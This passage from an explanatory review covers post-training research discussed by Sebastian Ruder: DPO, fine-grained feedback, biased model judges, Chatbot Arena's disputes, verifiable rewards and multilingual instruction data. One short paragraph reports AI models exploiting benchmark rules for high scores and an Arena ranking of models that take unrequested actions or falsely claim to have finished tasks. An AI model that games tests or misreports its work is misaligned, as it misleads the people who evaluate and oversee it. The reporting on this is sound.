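−log σ( *β* [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] ).

- *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the other answer.
- π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y*. π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from step 1.
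- *β* is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.
- σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm.

Training minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write the preferred answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to write the other. The scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is about 0.554, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

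Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. DPO scales the update by *β* times the example's weight, which here is σ(−0.3), or about 0.43. If the two log-ratios were swapped, so that the model favoured the wrong answer, the weight would be 0.57. The model therefore learns most from the pairs it currently ranks wrongly. Ruder highlights this weighting as important, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without it could cause a model to degenerate.

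Ruder argued that RLHF is complex and can be unstable, while DPO optimizes the same objective with a simple classification loss. He expected DPO to make it much easier to align models with human preferences, and therefore to matter for safety research. The link to safety is his own inference, since the DPO paper's experiments measured sentiment, summary quality and helpfulness.

Those experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. When Rafailov and colleagues had models summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The evidence on dialogue is weaker because the only PPO-trained model they tried never beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model they used for DPO. They instead compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled answers, as a rough stand-in for what PPO could achieve.

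On 19 December, in *NLP Research in the Era of LLMs*, Ruder used DPO to encourage researchers who can't afford large experiments. He pointed out that the DPO paper's tests included GPT-2-large, already an old model, trained on film reviews. Because the code was public and worked with common software, others soon applied DPO to newer models such as Llama-2. By March 2025 the method had enough variants and applications to warrant a review, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). But DPO is a favourable example for his argument, because it needs no new hardware or data and replaces a step that many developers already found troublesome.

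### More detailed and more immediate feedback

Ruder's other two picks change the feedback. A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part was bad. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark the errors in answers to factual questions, and trained three reward models on the results. One scores each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, one scores each sentence for factual errors, and one scores the whole answer for missing information. Reinforcement learning then uses a weighted sum of the three scores, and developers can change the weights to get, for example, shorter or more complete answers.

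The researchers report that this beat both ordinary RLHF and supervised fine-tuning on all three kinds of error. They also ran a simpler experiment on toxic language, where an existing classifier supplied the reward. GPT-2 had an average worst-case toxicity of 0.192. Training with one reward per answer reduced it to 0.130, and training with one reward per sentence reduced it to 0.081 and produced more fluent text.

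Ruder stresses that the detailed feedback takes no more time to collect, which is true per question but not per answer. Workers spent about six minutes per question on either task, but in that time they compared four answers for ordinary RLHF and marked up only one for the fine-grained version. They also agreed with each other more often about specific errors than about which answer was better overall.

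In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) collect feedback while people use the system. In their 3D game, a person and a software agent work together to collect sets of cards. The person types instructions and can press a positive or negative button at any time while the agent carries them out. The training program allows 0.2 seconds for human reaction time and assigns each press to the action it most likely refers to. Actions without feedback can take the reward of an action up to eight steps later, which raised the share of actions with a reward from 63% to 82%.

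After each round of games, Suhr and Artzi retrained the agent on all the data so far. Ruder reports that the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1% over 11 rounds. Players also adapted to the agent, but that explains only part of the improvement. The agent learned about as much from the feedback as from the same kind of data from human demonstrations. Ruder saw the study as a sketch of how assistants might keep learning from their users, although he noted that the game differs from ordinary text conversations. A chatbot user can't check an answer about medicine as easily as a player can see the agent walk to the wrong card.

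### Biased raters and model judges

Preference training and evaluations that rely on raters both depend on the quality of the raters' judgements. In *Instruction Tuning Vol. 2*, Ruder concluded that there was no clear gold standard for evaluating instruction-tuned models, because both human and automatic evaluations are biased. Gudibande and colleagues had shown that a confident style can hide factual errors from crowd workers. In *NLP Research in the Era of LLMs*, Ruder added that only experts may be qualified to judge specialised answers, and that disagreement between raters may reflect different perspectives rather than mistakes.

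A *model judge*, a language model that grades or compares answers, is cheaper but has its own biases. In the *Command R+* issue of April 2024, Ruder noted that model judges prefer longer answers and that the order of the answers affects their judgments. He also warned that a comparison in the same issue favoured GPT-4 Turbo because GPT-4 was the judge.

The DPO paper shows how much this can matter. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from three models with PPO's best summaries, and had both people and GPT-4 choose between them. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won.

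| Judge | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning only | PPO with very random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4, also asked which summary is more concise | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| People | 58% | 43% | 17% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and DPO narrowly lost to PPO. DPO won with the second prompt, which the researchers used for their main results because it matched people's judgments better. GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of the individual DPO comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%), so a judge can seem reliable on individual comparisons and still change the overall result.

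In May 2024, in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, Ruder described how this bias can get into training. MT-Bench, a popular set of open-ended questions, used GPT-4 as its judge. Developers who want a high score may train on text written by GPT-4, and their model then picks up GPT-4's style without its accuracy. Ruder warned that such a model can score higher with GPT-4 while people like it less. The claim about GPT-4's scores is more secure than the claim about people's preferences, because the crowd workers in Gudibande and colleagues' study were pleased with imitation models. People may notice the problem only if they check the facts.

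### Chatbot Arena

Ruder's preferred alternative was Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, which RLHF also uses to train reward models.

In *Command R+*, Ruder called Arena the closest thing available to an assessment of realistic use. He argued that because its conversations are new, there is no risk of contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions in training. Ruder disclosed that he worked for Cohere, and the issue promoted the company's model, which he introduced as the top open-weights model on Arena, meaning the best one that anyone could download. He also acknowledged that Arena conversations are often too short to show advanced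 abilities and that voters can fall for authoritative but false answers. A month later he added that developers can exploit voters' taste for certain formatting, style or humour, and that Arena covers a narrow range of subjects.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) went much further, after analysing 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models. Most of the team worked at Cohere, and some had submitted Command R+ to Arena. They mainly objected that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best one's score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4.

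This gives an advantage through luck alone, because every score is an estimate and the highest of several is usually too high, even if all the versions are equally good. To show this, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

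Singh and colleagues also found that Arena's prompts are less fresh than Ruder assumed. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, it received 7.3% again, word for word, in January 2025. Companies with more traffic on Arena see more of these prompts and can train on them. To estimate the benefit, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B.

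| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. This is close to the pattern Ruder warned about, although the team didn't test whether people liked the models less.

Arena's operators answered in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Their main points, and how well they hold up, are these:

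- *Size of the advantage.* LMArena estimates that picking the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes gradually remove the gain. Singh and colleagues' own simulation is a poor guide, since they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another.
- *Identical copies.* The two scores lie within each other's margin of error. This is true, but random error is exactly what a company exploits when it picks the higher score.
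- *Arena-Hard.* LMArena objects that a fixed test with a model judge can't show what would happen with human voters. That is a fair limit on the paper's claim about Arena, but it leaves the result about model-judged tests intact.
- *Open models.* LMArena puts their share of the data at 40.9%, against the 8.8% it attributes to the paper. The two sides hardly disagree, because the paper's low figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weights models gives 38.6%.

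LMArena also argued that any provider may test private versions, and that helping companies find their best model is good. The software developer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's earlier reply on social media ignored the incentive to submit dozens of versions and quietly drop the weaker ones.

Llama 4 was an earlier example of what that incentive can lead to. Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly downloadable version to Arena.

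Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the current rules, which address some of the critics' complaints. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, and it marks a score as preliminary if the votes date from before the model's release. But companies may still test several private versions, and Arena gives those results only to the company concerned. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and limit each company to about three versions at a time.

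Small advantages matter more now that the leading models have close scores. In the ranking for 16–22 November 2026, the top two models, both from Google, scored 1527 and 1520, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth. LMArena itself estimated that heavy private testing could temporarily lift a model from seventh place to third.

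Arena also has more at stake commercially. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) reports that by June 2026 Arena had annualised revenue of $100 million from selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Some of its customers are therefore companies whose models it ranks.

### Tests and rewards that a program can check

Ruder's other suggestion in *Vol. 2* was to use tests that need no judge. He named LMentry, M2C (which he co-wrote) and IFEval (which had come out that month). Such a test might ask for at least 300 words or a reply without commas, and a short program can check whether the model complied. The program can't measure the quality of the writing, and Ruder cautioned that such tests suit only certain uses. He advised designing evaluations for a particular application.

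Developers have since begun training models with automatic checks, a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one, for instance against a known solution. Training then makes the answers that pass more likely. The program replaces the reward model used in RLHF, so the model can't score well merely by writing answers that appeal to a learned judge. By 2026 this had become a standard stage of post-training, especially for models that reason through mathematics and programming problems.

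The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) shows where the new stage fits. Trillion Labs closely followed Tülu 3, an openly published recipe, when post-training this Korean-focused model.

| Stage | Training data | What decides which answers are good |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 800,000 prompts with answers | A Qwen model scores answers from 0 to 5, and only those above 3 stay |
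| DPO | About 200,000 pairs of answers | The same Qwen model picks the better answer |
| Verifiable rewards | 10,000 prompts, mostly mathematics | Reward functions for mathematics and following instructions |

The whole sequence cost about $900 in computing time, compared with $147,000 for training the base model. It includes DPO as a routine, affordable step, as Ruder had hoped, but the preferences come from a model rather than a person. Trillion Labs removed pairs whose answers differed greatly in length, to avoid the length bias that Ruder had mentioned in a footnote.

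Ruder did not predict the third stage in any of the issues, although he had described its main component. The *NeurIPS 2023 Primer* covers Parsel, a system that has a model write several versions of each part of a program and then tests them against required inputs and outputs. Parsel uses the tests to choose among finished answers, not to train the model as the third stage does.

Automatic checks can also go wrong. AI developers found in 2026 that their models could get high scores by exploiting a benchmark's rules without having the ability it was meant to measure, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026). Arena responded with a ranking that measures whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task.

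Arena has moved from fixed rules back to a model judge for one of its AI agent scores, which measures how reliably an agent uses computer commands. The old rules sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search result as a failure. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that a language model has decided whether each command really failed since October 2026.

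## Instruction data and post-training beyond English

In *Instruction Tuning Vol. 2*, Ruder noted that most instruction datasets are in English and that similar methods could produce data in other languages. Researchers had already machine-translated English datasets and added instructions to existing multilingual ones. A project Ruder was recruiting for took a slower approach, asking fluent speakers to write new examples.

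### English instructions on multilingual tasks

xP3 extends P3, the collection of English templates, to 46 languages and to programming code. As Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues describe in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), they added 30 datasets but kept the instructions in English. A model might see two Spanish sentences and an English question asking whether they mean the same thing. In a second version, xP3mt, they machine-translated the question as well, so that the expected answer became "Sí". *Instruction Tuning Vol. 1* puts the number of languages with translated prompts at 20.

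Muennighoff and colleagues trained two multilingual base models on this data, BLOOM with 176 billion parameters and Google's mT5 with 13 billion. Training on English data alone, from P3, raised BLOOM's score on sentence completion in other languages by over 50%. Ruder reports that training on xP3 brought further gains, even on English tasks. The researchers attribute the English gains to the extra tasks in xP3, so these gains aren't evidence that training on a variety of languages helps with English.

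English instructions are a drawback for people who write in other languages. The table shows accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Base model and training data | English instructions | Instructions translated by people |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, xP3 | 53.0% | 40.4% |
| BLOOM, xP3mt | 49.0% | 43.9% |
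| mT5, xP3 | 48.2% | 45.0% |
| mT5, xP3mt | 51.3% | 46.9% |

These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives slightly higher figures for BLOOM, but the pattern is the same. Translated prompts made BLOOM better at following instructions in other languages and worse at following them in English, while mT5 improved at both. On two of the other three tests, mT5's results with non-English prompts were mixed.

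xP3 also inherits the weakness that Ruder had pointed out in Natural Instructions, since most of its tasks are single sentences. After training on it, BLOOM wrote 70% fewer characters when solving programming problems, and the share it solved at the first attempt fell from 15.5% to 12.1%. Nor does "46 languages" mean that each language has a full range of tasks. Twi, which is spoken in Ghana, appears only in translation exercises.

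### Aya

Cohere's non-profit research arm organised the Aya project, which began in January 2023. Ruder appealed for contributors in Vol. 2, when the volunteers were in the last stage of writing. He later cited Aya in *Thoughts on the 2024 AI Job Market* as an example of the openness that attracted him to Cohere. He also co-authored the paper on the data, *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024).

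That paper describes two resources, the Aya Dataset and the Aya Collection. The first has 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of these pairs from scratch and edited the rest, which came from other volunteers, translations or templates. Only about 2% of the dataset is in English, compared with 42.8% of OpenAssistant. The Aya Collection has 513 million examples in 114 languages. To build it, fluent speakers wrote templates for 44 existing datasets, and the translation model NLLB translated another 19 into 101 languages.

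For *Aya Model* (2024), which Ruder did not co-write, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues trained mT5 on a selection of this data and several other sources.

| Source | Examples | Share in low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Templates from an extended xP3 | 168 million | 13.6% |
| Templates by Aya volunteers | 18.9 million | 5.2% |
| Machine-translated datasets | 7.5 million | 50.9% |
| Synthetic data, machine-translated | 6.8 million | 50.9% |
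| Other public datasets | 1.65 million | 2.0% |
| Written or edited by Aya volunteers | 199,500 | 56.2% |

Templates supply most of the examples, but they need an existing dataset, and few exist in low-resource languages. Translation can produce examples in any language that the translation model handles, but their quality is often poor. For example, NLLB translated the options in "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary" into the Spanish words for "discouraged or tired", losing the sense of "bleak" as a fish. The Aya team dropped its translations into two language-script combinations because they had too many errors. Even a perfect translation keeps the subjects that English speakers chose to write about. Aya's Telugu volunteers, by contrast, added as many examples as they could of the *sathakam*, a form of poetry that is taught in schools but that chatbots have little information about.

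The volunteers also rated examples from different sources, approving about 81% of the original Aya examples and about 50% of those from xP3. This comparison probably overstates Aya's advantage, because the raters were Aya contributors and the project had urged them to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs.

Human volunteers wrote only about 0.1% of the examples in the training mixture, and their contributions varied widely by language. Malagasy has 14,597 examples and Kurdish has 79. Burmese started with 35 volunteers, who withdrew when civil war broke out. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote everything, and one person wrote all the Zulu examples, so the data for some languages reflects the style and interests of only one or two people.

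The finished Aya model handles 101 languages. Üstün and colleagues compared it with mT5 trained only on the extended xP3. Aya scored 13.1% higher on tasks with a fixed set of answers and 11.7% higher on tasks that require writing, and people preferred its answers 75% of the time in seven languages. Because the two models share a base, the gain must come mainly from the data. But the new mixture added human, translated, and synthetic examples, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the volunteers' writing contributed.

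### Languages with almost no text

People speak about 7,000 languages, and Aya covers a small fraction of them. In *NLP Research in the Era of LLMs*, Ruder pointed out that a language with little text online may still have word lists, undigitised books, podcasts or videos. He added that many languages are mainly spoken, so serving them will require models that process speech as well as text.

He developed one of these ideas in *True Zero-shot MT*, the February 2024 issue on machine translation. He estimates that the web has usable text for about 1,500 languages, leaving some 5,500 that a model may never have seen. Linguists have often documented such languages in word lists, translated sentences and grammar books, much like the materials an adult learner would use. A model that accepts very long prompts can try to translate with all of these in its prompt. By "true zero-shot", Ruder means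 that the model's training data included no text in the language, although its prompt may contain plenty.

His main evidence is a test called Machine Translation from One Book. It uses Kalamang, an endangered language with fewer than 200 speakers that is almost absent from training data. To set a human baseline, the lead researcher, Garrett Tanzer, read a Kalamang grammar for more than ten hours and then translated the test sentences over several weeks. The first models the team tested did worse than Tanzer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then did much better at translating from English into Kalamang, and Ruder describes its result as close to human level, although Tanzer was a beginner, not a native speaker.

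Ruder wanted to see comparisons with cheaper methods, such as fine-tuning a small part of the model or retrieving only the relevant passages of the book. He also warned that text translation is of limited use to communities that rarely write their language. Gemini had sentences and a word list as well as the grammar, so its score alone doesn't show that it learned from the grammatical explanations. Ruder also cites a collection of 1,133 linguistics puzzles, many of which ask the solver to work out a language's rules from a few translated sentences. The best model solved only 38.7% of the harder ones.

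The method also leaves the model unchanged, so the book has to be in every prompt. For a language with a moderate amount of text, more training is an alternative. In the *EMNLP 2023 Primer*, Ruder recommended a study of Finnish as a blueprint. The researchers trained several models on Finnish alone and continued training BLOOM on Finnish. The adapted BLOOM did best.

### Answering in the wrong language

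Instruction tuning can make a model worse in languages its base model already handles. For example, the assistant may reply in English to a user who writes in Korean. Ruder had encountered this problem before, as co-author of a paper on mmT5, a model with separate components for each language that appears in the *EMNLP 2023 Primer*. When researchers trained models to summarise in one language and tested them in others, mmT5 wrote in the right language 99% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary mT5.

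*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) studied the problem in chat models. Ruder was one of three equal lead contributors, all at Cohere. The team assembled 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. In 2,600 of them the user writes in one language and expects an answer in it, and in the other 4,500 an English prompt asks for an answer in another language. A language-identification program checks every line of the answer, and the answer fails if any line is in the wrong language. The test is cheap to run because it needs no judge, but it doesn't check whether the answer makes sense.

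When users wrote in their own language, the 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 passed 48.3% and 46.0% of the time, and neither passed any Korean prompts. Mistral Large passed 69.9% of the time, while Cohere's Command R+, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 (released soon after Llama 3) all scored above 99%. The second kind of prompt was harder, and the best model, a later version of Command R+, passed 95.4% of the time.

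Instruction tuning was the likely cause of the wrong-language responses. On six languages including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, the Llama 2 base model stayed in the right language 98.5% of the time and the chat version 6.0%. Base models often continue or translate a prompt instead of answering it, so the base model's score is less impressive than it looks. To test the explanation directly, the team trained Command R's base model in several ways.

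| Training | Own language: every line correct | Own language: no stray foreign words | English prompt, other language: every line correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| English supervised fine-tuning | 77.8% | 96.2% | 78.3% |
| The same, then English preference training | 74.3% | 90.9% | 85.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10% multilingual | 98.3% | 95.5% | 78.2% |
| The same, then preference training, 50% multilingual | 98.9% | 93.4% | 89.4% |

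English-only training made the model more likely to switch out of the user's language, and making just 10% of the data multilingual nearly eliminated whole lines in the wrong language. Most of that 10% was machine-translated, so translated data seems good enough for teaching a model which language to answer in, whatever its other faults.

Preference training increased the number of stray foreign words in both cases, though by less when half the data was multilingual. Without any training, five worked examples in the prompt brought the base model to 99.0% and 95.0% on the two line-level tests. The base model therefore already had the ability, and training affected whether it used it.

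Models tend to switch languages where several next words are plausible. In 15 Chinese answers from Command R, the researchers found nine switches into English. The model was choosing among 3.6 candidate tokens on average at those points, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, which makes the choice more random, cut the share of answers free of stray English words from 96.3% to 86.5%.

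Nine cases are few, but later work supports the idea. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) traces the failures to particular neurons in a model's last layers. Editing those neurons reduced language confusion without harming the model's general ability.

### Preferences in other languages

Preference training also raises the question of whether the reward model can judge answers in languages other than English. Ruder and his co-authors tested this in *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024). They started with RewardBench, a set of English prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated it into 23 languages with Google Translate. They then removed badly translated examples and those that made sense only in English. A judge scores a point whenever it prefers the better answer, so guessing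 would score 50%.

The team compared ordinary reward models, model judges and models trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward. The model judges did 3% worse on average in the other languages than in English, and the other two kinds did more than 8% worse.

| Model | Kind | Average | Worst language | Best language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Model judge | 83.5% | Persian, 81.9% | French, 85.2% |
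| Gemma 2 9B | Model judge | 76.6% | Korean, 74.3% | Dutch and Portuguese, 77.8% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 76.2% | Hebrew, 64.0% | Spanish, 79.8% |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO | 68.1% | Persian, 57.5% | German, 73.6% |

Gemma and the Llama-based reward model, in the two middle rows, are about the same size and have nearly the same average score, but Gemma's scores stay within 4 points across languages while the reward model's vary by almost 16. A reward model's average can therefore hide that it is unreliable for some of its intended users. This makes Trillion Labs' decision to use a Qwen model to judge preferences for its Korean-focused model look sensible.

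The benchmark measures whether a judge applies English preferences consistently in other languages, not what speakers of those languages prefer. Gureja and colleagues found examples where the preference reversed after translation. Native speakers who checked samples in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the original labels 80% to 87% of the time. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after the researchers filtered the data and discussed disagreements with the speakers. The researchers attribute most of the disagreements to annotation errors, such as choosing a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal.

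They also didn't test whether a better benchmark score leads to a better chatbot. Neither this study nor the one on language confusion provides much evidence about the languages Aya was built for, because every language in the two benchmarks has a high or medium amount of data by the Aya paper's classification.

English is also the starting point for methods of multilingual preference training. Gureja and colleagues describe three.

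- Okapi's developers had a model answer translated Alpaca instructions, translated the answers back into English and asked ChatGPT to rank them. They used the rankings to train a reward model for RLHF.
- Another team worked on reasoning with repeated rounds of DPO. It ranked a model's solutions in other languages by how well a translation model could predict the correct English solution from each.
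- A Cohere team translated ShareGPT prompts into 23 languages and collected answers from two of the company's models. It used the resulting preferences to compare ways of training an 8-billion-parameter Aya model.

These methods avoid the cost of hiring raters in every language. The second suits mathematics because a correct solution is correct in any language, but an English standard may reward the wrong answer to questions about manners, food or politics.

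Cohere's later report, *Command A* (2025), describes a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses. The company used model merging to combine expert-level abilities in several specialities into a single set of weights. Ruder had named a related goal, modular instruction-tuned models, as a research direction in Vol. 2.

### From human languages to programming languages

Models write Python and C++ well because public code in them is plentiful, and do worse in low-resource programming languages. *Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Ruder co-wrote, tested whether reinforcement learning in one programming language improves a model's code in others. For Llama 3.1 it didn't help, and sometimes made the model's code in the other languages worse. This is surprising because most programming skills are the same in every language, and English-only instruction tuning had helped BLOOM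 in other human languages.

The researchers suggest two reasons. Web pages often contain the same text in two human languages, which lets a model learn that they correspond, whereas a code file is nearly always in a single programming language. Programming languages also tend to specialise, so a model sees them used for different kinds of work.

Wu, Wang and colleagues address this by adding a supervised fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on nearly identical requests paired with equivalent programs in several programming languages. They report that reinforcement learning in one language then transferred better to languages it had not covered. The model's internal representations of programs with the same function also moved closer together, regardless of language. They hypothesize that this explains the improvement.

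This is close to the translation approach used for xP3mt and Aya, but the results are easier to check. A developer can run two programs on the same inputs to see whether they agree, whereas no comparable test would have caught the mistranslated fish.
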